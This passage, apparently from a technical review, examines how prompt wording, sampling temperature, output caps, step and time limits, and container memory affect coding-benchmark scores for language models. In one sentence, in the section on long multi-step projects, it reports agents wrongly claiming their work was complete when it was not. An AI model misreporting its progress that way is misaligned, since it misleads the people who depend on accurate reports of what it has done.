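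In Python, none of the longer system prompts changed pass@1 by a statistically significant amount compared with the shortest. Java results were also fairly stable until the researchers added examples. With the shortest system prompt at temperature 0, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 86 Java tasks (37.39%) without examples and 16 (6.96%) with the three fixed examples. A longer system prompt raised the pass rate with examples to 29.57%.

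The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell only from 32.61% to 29.57%. With the fixed examples, it therefore scored more than 20 points higher than the largest model. Cheng and Mastropaolo think the examples misled the larger models. However, they do not report how many programs used a wrong method and how many merely failed to fit into the surrounding Java code, so the drop could be due to a weakness in reasoning or a format mismatch.

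Missing information can look like sensitivity to wording. The largest Qwen model passed one task with only one of the five system prompts. With the shortest prompt, it treated a variable called `buffer` as a special buffer object, when the project used a plain array of bytes. A model that has to guess what a variable contains may guess differently after any change to the prompt, so a pass may be due more to luck than to better instructions.

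Changing only the layout of the question, not the answer, had a small effect. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) gave GPT-4o the HumanEval tasks in their original form and in JSON, Markdown and YAML. Over ten attempts per task, the average pass rates were 88.6% for the original, 90.1% for JSON, 89.0% for Markdown and 87.3% for YAML.

A fifth version, in which a small Mistral model rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer, scored only 74.8%. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten tasks, compared with 3.7% of the originals. These consistent failures suggest that the rewriting removed or distorted requirements, which is a risk whenever a model is used to improve benchmark prompts.

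Asking for reasoning can raise scores, but the gain depends on which model writes the reasoning. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested six models, including GPT-5, and found that structured reasoning raised pass@1 by 5–12% on average, while the bare instruction "Let's think step by step" sometimes lowered it. Another model, GPT-5-Mini, wrote the structured plans, and its plans gave a pass@1 7.5% higher than plans in the same template from a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of a weaker model's gain may therefore come from GPT-5-Mini's help with the solution rather than from an existing ability that the original prompt had hidden.

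### When a worse prompt gives a better answer

The average losses on LiveCodeBench were small because gains offset most of them. When Akli and colleagues made the wording vaguer, each model solved an average of 41 tasks it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved before. In one problem, the program has to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The original prompt gave an upper limit for road lengths, and a note in an example warned about very large numbers. With that prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road from twice the total length. Without the limit, it correctly subtracted the longest path through the network.

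Akli and colleagues examined by hand cases where a changed prompt turned a failure into a pass. They concluded that certain words, names and limits prompt the model to use a memorised method that does not fit the task. But across the ten models, typing errors that were not supposed to change the task turned 296 failures into passes (the paper's total minus the other two categories), about as many as the 294 from removing a requirement. Many of the new passes may therefore come from borderline tasks that almost any change to the prompt can tip either way. Vaguer wording produced 411 new passes, so misleading cues are a more plausible explanation there.

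### Whether sensitivity is a weakness of the model

Evaluators can find losses from a format mismatch by regrading the saved responses with a better parser, since the programs stay the same. To find losses from missing information, they have to add it to the prompt and collect new responses. If scores still differ between prompts with the same content, and the harness can read every answer, the difference comes from the model.

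If a harmless change of wording lowers a model's pass rate, that is arguably a real weakness. A programmer who can solve a task should also be able to solve the reworded version, and users do not all word tasks the way benchmark designers do. The failures count against a model judged by its average over prompts, but not under Branwen's standard that one working prompt is enough to show ability.

It is harder to tell a model limit from a setup effect when the prompt carries the same information in a less helpful form. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original HumanEval prompts and 96.3% with vaguer descriptions, but 89.0% when Akli and colleagues also replaced the function names with less informative ones. A name such as `intersperse` describes the task, so replacing it removes a little information as well as changing the wording. Requiring answers in JSON is a similar borderline case.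 Escaping line breaks is unrelated to designing an algorithm, but a coding product that passes every edit through JSON needs a model that escapes them reliably.

### Newer models

Scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini varied about half as much across the 27 prompts as those for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's work on making the newer family follow instructions. Their higher scores may also have contributed, because a model that solves nearly 90% of the tasks has little room to improve with a better prompt.

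Rudyk and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python tasks. With two examples added to the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved an average of about eight more tasks, but GPT-4o only about two more. In the Qwen family, the older model solved four fewer tasks with the same examples, while the newer one solved about two more. Mistral's newer model gained slightly more than its older one, but it is also far larger, so age is not the only difference between them. GPT-4o did solve about eight more tasks when the prompt combined correct and deliberately wrong examples.

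Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, and their plain prompt scored 42.3% on the same 195 tasks, compared with 47.7% in the original. This gap is larger than the gain of about four points that GPT-4o got from its most helpful prompt. They had capped output at 1,024 tokens and accessed the model through a different service, but they did not establish whether either caused the gap.

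Newer models can do worse than older ones with some edit formats. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's own coding tool uses search-and-replace, whereas OpenAI trains its models to use a patch format. Willison also reports another developer's finding that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes sent malformed requests to the edit tool of Pi, an independent harness, although older Anthropic models did not. The developer suspects that training on Anthropic's own tools made the newer models worse at using others. No controlled experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a newer model may score below its ability in a harness that suited its predecessor.

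The evidence therefore suggests that some newer OpenAI models are less sensitive to prompt wording, but it does not show a general trend. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so the experiments do not show how much wording matters for later models.

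## Controlled experiments on temperature and number of attempts

Two evaluators can send a model the same prompt, extract its answers in the same way and still report different pass rates, because they sampled the answers differently. The model first gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into probabilities, where T is the temperature:

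p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A small T widens the gaps between tokens and a large T narrows them. Suppose that only three tokens are plausible at some point, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

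The formula doesn't work at T = 0, where the software simply takes token A.

If the correct program needs token B at this point, the model never writes it at temperature 0 but does so about a quarter of the time at temperature 1. If the program instead needs token A at twenty such points in a row, the model gets all twenty right every time at temperature 0, 87% of the time at 0.2, and about once in 3,500 attempts at 1. Most positions in real code are far less uncertain than this, but a long program has many positions.

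### Why the best temperature depends on k

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. They explained that a higher temperature produces more varied programs, and pass@100 requires only one of them to work.

Variety is only part of the explanation. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) points out that pass@k for a single task with independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt passes. The temperature that maximizes p therefore maximizes pass@k for every k. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because more randomness raises p on some tasks and lowers it on others.

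Jeong gives an example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. As the temperature rises from the bottom to the top of its range, p falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy tasks and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard ones. With one attempt, the lowest temperature gives the best pass rate, 42.5%. With ten attempts at that temperature, the easy tasks almost always pass, so nearly all the failures are on hard tasks. Raising the temperature to about two-thirds of the way up the range then increases pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%, but lowers pass@1 to 37.5%.

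Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how pass rates on real tasks change with temperature. They typically drew 1,500 answers per task at each of at least 16 temperatures, using four open models on LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks. On some tasks, a model always passed at temperature 0 and passed less often as the temperature rose. On others, it always failed at 0, passed most often at some higher temperature, and passed less often beyond that. A fair number of the tasks that failed at 0 were easy, and a little randomness was enough to get the model away from the one wrong answer it gave at 0. A single run at temperature 0 would make these look like tasks the model can't do.

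With k attempts, temperature matters mainly for tasks that need roughly k attempts, because much easier tasks pass and much harder ones fail whatever the temperature. Orly and colleagues found that each fixed temperature they compared did about 10% worse than the best mixture of temperatures for some values of k, but a single temperature chosen to suit k came close to the mixture. A 10% difference is enough to affect a comparison between models, but it would not explain a pass rate of 2%.

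The best temperature doesn't always rise with the number of attempts. *Devstral* (2025) tested a coding agent at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Pass@1 was about 43% at every temperature. With more attempts, the two lower temperatures tended to do better than the two higher ones, though the test stopped at four attempts. Jeong also constructs a case in which most tasks gain from randomness. In that case, the best temperature falls from the top of the range for one attempt to below the middle for very many.

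### Models with recommended or fixed temperatures

Evaluations often use temperature 0, which can be a poor choice for models that reason at length before answering. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this kind of looping in a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that reached the output cap fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. A smaller model, compressed in the same way, looped in more than 90% of its answers at both temperatures, and its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Heavy compression damages a model,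 so an uncompressed one may loop less.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developers suggest. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 agent runs.

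One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its suggested temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0 in the simpler harness. In R2E-Gym, the harness used in its training, the figures were 34.4% and 19.2%. Setting the temperature to 0 thus lowered the model's score by more than a third in both harnesses. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its suggested temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference easily explained by chance.

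Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. Its training may also have made it dependent on the higher temperature. DeepSWE is a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B, which lost only 1.6 points at temperature 0 in R2E-Gym. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but either way 20.4% understates what DeepSWE can do.

Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for some newer models. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says that the service ignores any custom temperature, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the same of the next version. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting too. This protects users from choosing a bad temperature, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the Codex experiment on these models. If a published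 setup lists "temperature 0" for one of them, that setting had no effect.

### How much scores vary between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the ten runs within each combination, which all used the same setup. The gap between the lowest and highest score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of five points.

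Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If task i has a success probability of p_i and the N tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the pass rate is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

Tasks that always pass or always fail add nothing to the standard deviation of the pass rate across runs, and tasks that pass half the time add the most. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 3.9 points for HumanEval's 164. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

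If an agent's score has a standard deviation of σ points between runs, each agent needs about 15.7(σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points at the 5% significance level. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. A single run may be enough to show a difference of ten points or more, so variation between runs cannot account for DeepSWE's loss at temperature 0.

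Results on individual tasks can vary widely between runs even when the average is fairly stable. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, was 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it therefore passed some attempts and failed others on about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in the simpler harness, the share was 27%. A single run gives little evidence of whether such tasks are within the model's ability.

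### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the suggested settings, even though temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token, which should give the same program every time.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits come from very long sums, and small rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one machine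 setup, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

Yuan and colleagues link the changing order of addition to how a graphics processor schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines, an AI company, disagrees, because repeating the same multiplication on the same processor always gives identical results. It argues that the order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

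The company tested this by sending one question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

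Other tests also show that batch size can change a model's output and that software can remove the effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that one Qwen3-8B answer changed at token 58 in a batch of 8, but not in the larger batches tested. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, a program for running models. With the fix, one prompt that had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials produced only one.

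Processor setup and batch size have a modest effect on scores when answers are short. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On easy LiveCodeBench tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was 1.7 and 2.3 points for the two reasoning models, which write long answers, and at most 1 point for the other two. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the standard deviation to below 0.4 points for all four models.

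Small differences between runs have more time to grow in agent tasks. In one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

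Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, a single run would be no more informative about such a task. The model would pass every time or fail every time, and the result would not show how close it had been to the other outcome.

### What zero successes show

If a model has probability p of passing a task, the chance of no passes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for p = 0.01. Its last column gives the highest plausible p after n failures in n attempts, meaning that any higher p would produce this result less than 5% of the time. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

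| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if p = 0.01 | Highest plausible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

One failure is almost no evidence that a model cannot solve a task, and even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. Codex undid a simple scrambling of letters with probability 0.005 per attempt, so an evaluator who made 100 attempts would have seen no successes 61% of the time.

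In a large benchmark, even 300 attempts per task will miss some tasks that a model can solve. If a model had a 1% chance of success per attempt on each of 100 tasks, about five of them would still show no success. Making 300 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified would also take 150,000 agent runs, or about 64 billion tokens at the average length of the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. Testing in this way whether a model is unable to solve a task is practical for short functions but rarely for agents.

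The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. At temperature 0 they are nearly identical, so 300 failures may provide little more evidence than one.

The upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt passes, applies only to the setup used for the attempts. Fetanat's Qwen model failed most MBPP tasks 128 times in a row, which puts p below about 2.3% for each of those tasks. But the prompts left out the function's name, so p could be higher with prompts that include it.

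Changing the prompt can help even when no information is missing. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) had models rewrite programming problems as short stories that kept the limits and examples. With ten attempts per problem for both the original and story versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 60.0% to 67.6% on problems from the competition site Codeforces, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 38.9% to 50.6%. On HumanEval, Gemini's score did not change and GPT-4.1-mini's fell slightly.

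Some of the gain on Codeforces may come from the extra work of choosing an algorithm for the story. Temperature may matter too. Jang and colleagues generated the stories at 1.0 but the code at 0.2, a low setting for ten attempts, so the stories may have supplied variety that a higher temperature would also have given. In either case, ten failures with the original text did not show the limit of what these models could do.

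### When a high pass@k overstates ability

More attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass. If the tests wrongly accept one attempt in 200, a model that cannot solve the task still has a 39% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. In the earlier formula, f therefore grows with k. The score does not distinguish a rare lucky pass from a rare correct solution, so evaluators have to read the passing programs or run stronger tests to tell them apart. For this reason, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which drew 1,024 answers per question at each temperature above 0, used GPT-5 to check the reasoning behind answers to competition mathematics problems.

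Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts remains when the hidden tests can't be used to choose among them. They used Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, at temperature 0.8. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. Its pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the hidden tests, was 77.5%. Choosing the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability according to the model, without using the tests, gave 44.5%. A user who could not check the programs would have got less than a fifth of the improvement that pass@100 suggests.

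## Controlled experiments on limits of length, time and memory

Besides choosing the prompt and sampling settings, evaluators set limits on how much a model can write, how long it can work and how much memory it can use. Reaching one of these limits usually leaves a trace in the log, unlike many other causes of failure.

| Limit | What it ends | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sequence | The response, once the model writes a chosen string | A complete function that lacks a helper or a later line |
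| Output cap | The response, after a set number of tokens | The stop reason "length", and often an unclosed bracket or no code at all |
| Step limit | The run, after a set number of model calls or commands | A step count equal to the limit and no submit command |
| Wall-clock limit | A command or the whole run, after a set time | A timeout error, or a last message announcing an action that never follows |
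| Memory ceiling | A process or the whole container | An out-of-memory error or a lost container |

These traces show that a limit ended the attempt, but the model might have failed even with a higher limit. The classification rules for failed agent runs in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) therefore call for both labels when a run timed out and its unfinished work contains a clear bug.

A limit can be ruled out as the cause of failures when the answers lack the signs it would leave. Fetanat checked whether an output cap had caused the bracket errors in the further-trained Qwen models. Of 36,051 answers from one model that Python could not parse, only one had the unclosed bracket that a cut-off typically leaves.

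### Stop sequences and output caps

Stop sequences matter most for models without instruction training, which often keep writing after the answer is complete. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) describes a rule that keeps only the first line of the output, which makes correct multi-line Python expressions fail. It also reports that earlier comparisons were skewed because evaluators cut different models' outputs in different ways. Stopping too late can also lower scores. In *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023), adding one more stop string on a benchmark improved the results of both the paper's method and the baselines.

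*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) capped responses at 256 tokens. Functions in Java and C# sit inside a class. When the model was left to close the class itself, it sometimes wrote another function and could hit the cap. The harness therefore stopped the model at the end of the first function and added the bracket that closes the class.

An output cap that is far too low can hide almost all of a model's ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* varied only the cap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems:

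| Output cap (tokens) | Responses cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses were complete but 51.55% were correct, so some of the cut-off responses already contained the right answer. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, 8.4% were correct at the same cap, because the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning and never started its answer. A cap that is long enough when a model answers directly can therefore be too short when it reasons first.

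Coding evaluations now use much larger caps, but some models still reach them. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models five times on each of 100 recent hard LiveCodeBench problems, with a cap of 128,000 tokens. Two GPT-5.6 models never reached the cap, Claude Fable 5 reached it in 3 of 500 responses, and Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150.

Raising Qwen's cap to 250,000 tokens increased its pass rate from 66.8% to 70.0%. Although 30% of its responses had reached the earlier cap, the gain was small for two reasons. Many of the cut-off responses already contained a complete solution, which the model was still rechecking. Others would never have ended. Eight responses used all 250,000 tokens without producing code, and one repeated the same short phrase 7,743 times.

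To test the lower cap, Gao and colleagues cut the stored responses off at 128,000 tokens and graded them again instead of generating new ones. Reusing the responses removes random variation from the comparison. This is valid because the server enforces the cap and the cap is not in the model's input, so the model would have generated the same text up to that point.

At the lower cap, 35 of Qwen's 500 responses contained no code. Excluding them raises its pass rate to only 71.8%, so most of its failures had other causes. But Qwen solved 28 of those 35 cases when a different harness split the work into shorter calls. That harness also planned the work and ran example tests, so the gain is not due to the shorter calls alone.

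### Is unfinished reasoning useful?

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), researchers shortened stored reasoning on two sets of Python tasks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, and had a model write a new answer from what was left. They could remove about half of the reasoning without a significant change in accuracy. At least on short functions, much of the reasoning is apparently unnecessary for the final program, so a model whose reasoning stops halfway may still be able to answer.

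*Broken Chains* (2026) found the opposite for one model on reasoning problems that included competition mathematics. With half of its usual token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when its reasoning was incomplete and 53% when it did not reason at all. With 30% of the budget, the scores were 7% and 47%. Other models did much better, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. The tasks may also explain the difference between the two studies, since a half-finished calculation can be less useful than a half-finished discussion of a short function.

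In both studies, the limit applied only to the reasoning, and the model could still answer. A plain output cap is harsher because the harness may receive no answer.

### Cut-off responses in OpenCode

The harness determines whether a cut-off response ends an agent's run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 447 SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The pass rate with OpenCode was 8 to 9 points lower than with the other two.

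OpenCode capped each response at 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue after a cut-off. In 34 trials the last response ended this way, and 33 of those trials failed. In 32 of the 34, the model had not changed any files. Claude Code also had responses cut off in 52 trials, but it almost always prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the cap. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote more than 13,000 tokens in one response.

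The follow-up experiments give less conclusive evidence of an artefact than this result appears to. Liu and Han first ruled out the time limit as the explanation. On the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode had a shorter wall-clock limit than Claude Code, but giving it the same limit raised its passes only from 31 to 32 of 89 trials.

They then took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode trial had ended at the cap and ran each twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials. The p-value was 0.076, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the cap had no effect. The result favours the artefact explanation but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

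In a third experiment, they gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to continue a response, and tested it on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off or without changing any file. It passed 63.4% of trials with the prompt and 58.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). OpenCode thus passed more than half of the trials when simply rerun on tasks it had previously failed. Without these reruns for comparison, the prompt would have seemed to fix 63% of the failures.

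By a rough calculation, the cap may have lowered OpenCode's score by 4 points, about half of its deficit. This assumes that the 33 failed trials would have passed at the rerun rate of 58.5%, which would add about 19 solved tasks. The experiment with the larger cap produced a smaller gain of 13 extra passes over two runs, or about 1.5 points on the full set, possibly because fewer responses reached the old cap in those runs. The cap probably explains part of the deficit, but the experiments do not show that it explains all of it.

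The same cap did little harm to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which writes shorter responses. Its scores with the three harnesses were within two points of one another on these tasks.

### Step limits that the model does not know about

An agent that doesn't know its step limit cannot plan for it. According to *Scrouting* (2026), no prompt in SWE-bench Pro's official harness mentions the limit of 50 model calls or the cost limit of $2 per attempt. When an agent reaches either limit, the harness submits the agent's changes so far. A repair that the agent was still checking is therefore submitted, but an agent that spends all 50 calls reading the code has no repair to submit.

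*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested how much it matters whether a model knows its remaining budget. Gemini 3 Flash worked on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with at most 50 tool calls per task. Showing the model its remaining budget raised its pass rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, at about the same cost. The first score evidently understated what the model could do within 50 calls. The limit caused failures mainly because the model did not know about it.

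*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports similar behaviour during the setup of its experiment. Without a running count, agents tended to spend all 120 permitted commands exploring and then submit nothing, so the researchers added the count to every command's output. A count does not help every model, though. The harness in *CodeClash* (2025) showed the step number and the limit after each step, but some models still often used up all 30 steps.

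*SWE-CI* (2026) argues that extra turns do not make up for limited ability. Among its 20 models, the weaker ones tended to use all 20 turns without meeting the remaining requirements, while the stronger ones finished early. But every model had the same limit, so the comparison does not show what the weaker models would have done with 40 turns. Testing that requires varying the limit itself, just as the Gemini experiment varied the information about the limit.

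### Correct patches at the time limit

When time runs out, the evaluator can grade the unfinished work or count the run as a failure. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) had planned to count these runs as failures but ended up grading the patch present when the harness stopped the agent after 20 minutes. Of 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had a passing patch, which means the model had solved the task but had not declared itself finished.

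The rule for scoring runs that reach the time limit can change which harness scores higher. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 tasks in Anthropic's own harness and in deepagents, a harness that works with several companies' models. In deepagents, 32 of 160 runs reached the time limit, and 11 of these passed when their unfinished patches were graded. Only one run in Anthropic's harness reached the limit, and it failed. With this grading, deepagents scored 50.0% and Anthropic's harness 48.8%. If runs that reached the limit had counted as failures, as originally planned, deepagents would have scored about 43%, almost six points below Anthropic's harness. The 1.2-point difference is well within chance, and the larger one may be too, but a reader who saw the larger one could easily have concluded that deepagents made the model worse at programming.

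The effect is even larger in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with a limit of 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those runs still passed. Its pass rate on the 642 tasks was 94.9%, but it would have been about 85% if runs that reached the limit had counted as failures. The limit had little effect under the rule that Dan and colleagues used, which allowed those runs to pass. Only 13 failed runs had reached the limit, so more time could have raised the pass rate by at most about 2 points.

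Other benchmarks have stricter timeout rules or distinguish between causes of timeouts. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has produced a submission file. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) counts a run as failed if time runs out while the agent is working. If time runs out during preparation or final grading, it records an infrastructure error, so a slow installation doesn't count against the model.

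### How often time is the obstacle

Very short time limits can prevent nearly any success. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote tests for existing programs. With 60 seconds per task, on average only 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests ran successfully. These shares rose sharply with more time. But when the Python limit rose from 300 to 600 seconds, a measure of how well the tests matched the intended behaviour fell slightly for all three agents.

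When runs are allowed several hours, most failures have causes other than the time limit. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) allowed five hours per run, and 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Even if more time had raised their average to 33.2, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine recent models on long projects, allowing two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the available time. In about half of all failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete. A longer limit would not directly help an agent that stops early and wrongly reports that it has finished.

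A time limit can lower one model's score while having almost no effect on another's, and averages across models can hide this difference. Qwen 3.8 Max ran out of time in 39% of its failed steps and MiMo 2.6 Pro in 24%. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the session time limit stopped 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs on one set of tasks, but only 0.3% of a much smaller model's runs on different hardware.

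Long runs also fail more often for reasons unrelated to the limit. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. This may be because harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. When Zeng and colleagues compared one model's passing and failing attempts at the same step, both took about the same time. Low scores among runs that reach a time limit are therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failures.

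### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a controlled experiment on the machines that run coding agents. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from those on the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container problems.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced each task's recommended memory and processing power. Container software has one setting for the amount it guarantees a container and another for the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

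Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no upper limit. The infrastructure error rate fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

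The intermediate results do not support the conclusion that crashes had hidden 6 points of ability. As resources increased to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the pass rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution. The share of runs that crash is therefore not an estimate of e, the share of solvable tasks that a model fails because of the setup.

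Beyond three times the recommended resources, the pattern reversed, with errors falling by only another 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4. More memory must therefore have helped even in some runs that would not have ended in an infrastructure error. It let agents install large packages, start resource-heavy processes and run memory-intensive test suites.

The task `bn-fit-modify` involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing several large Python libraries for data analysis. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory, so the memory limit determines which approach can pass.

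The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the usual amount raised the pass rate by 1.54 points. The Terminal-Bench effect was in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

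The grader can also run out of memory after the model has finished. The original SWE-bench Pro grader ran every test in its Go repositories, including those unrelated to the task. Dan and colleagues restricted it to the relevant parts of the code on 253 tasks, which removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts. These failures were artefacts of the grading setup, since removing them required no change to the submitted patches.

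### Choosing limits that do not affect the score

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this condition and removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without making the tasks noticeably easier.

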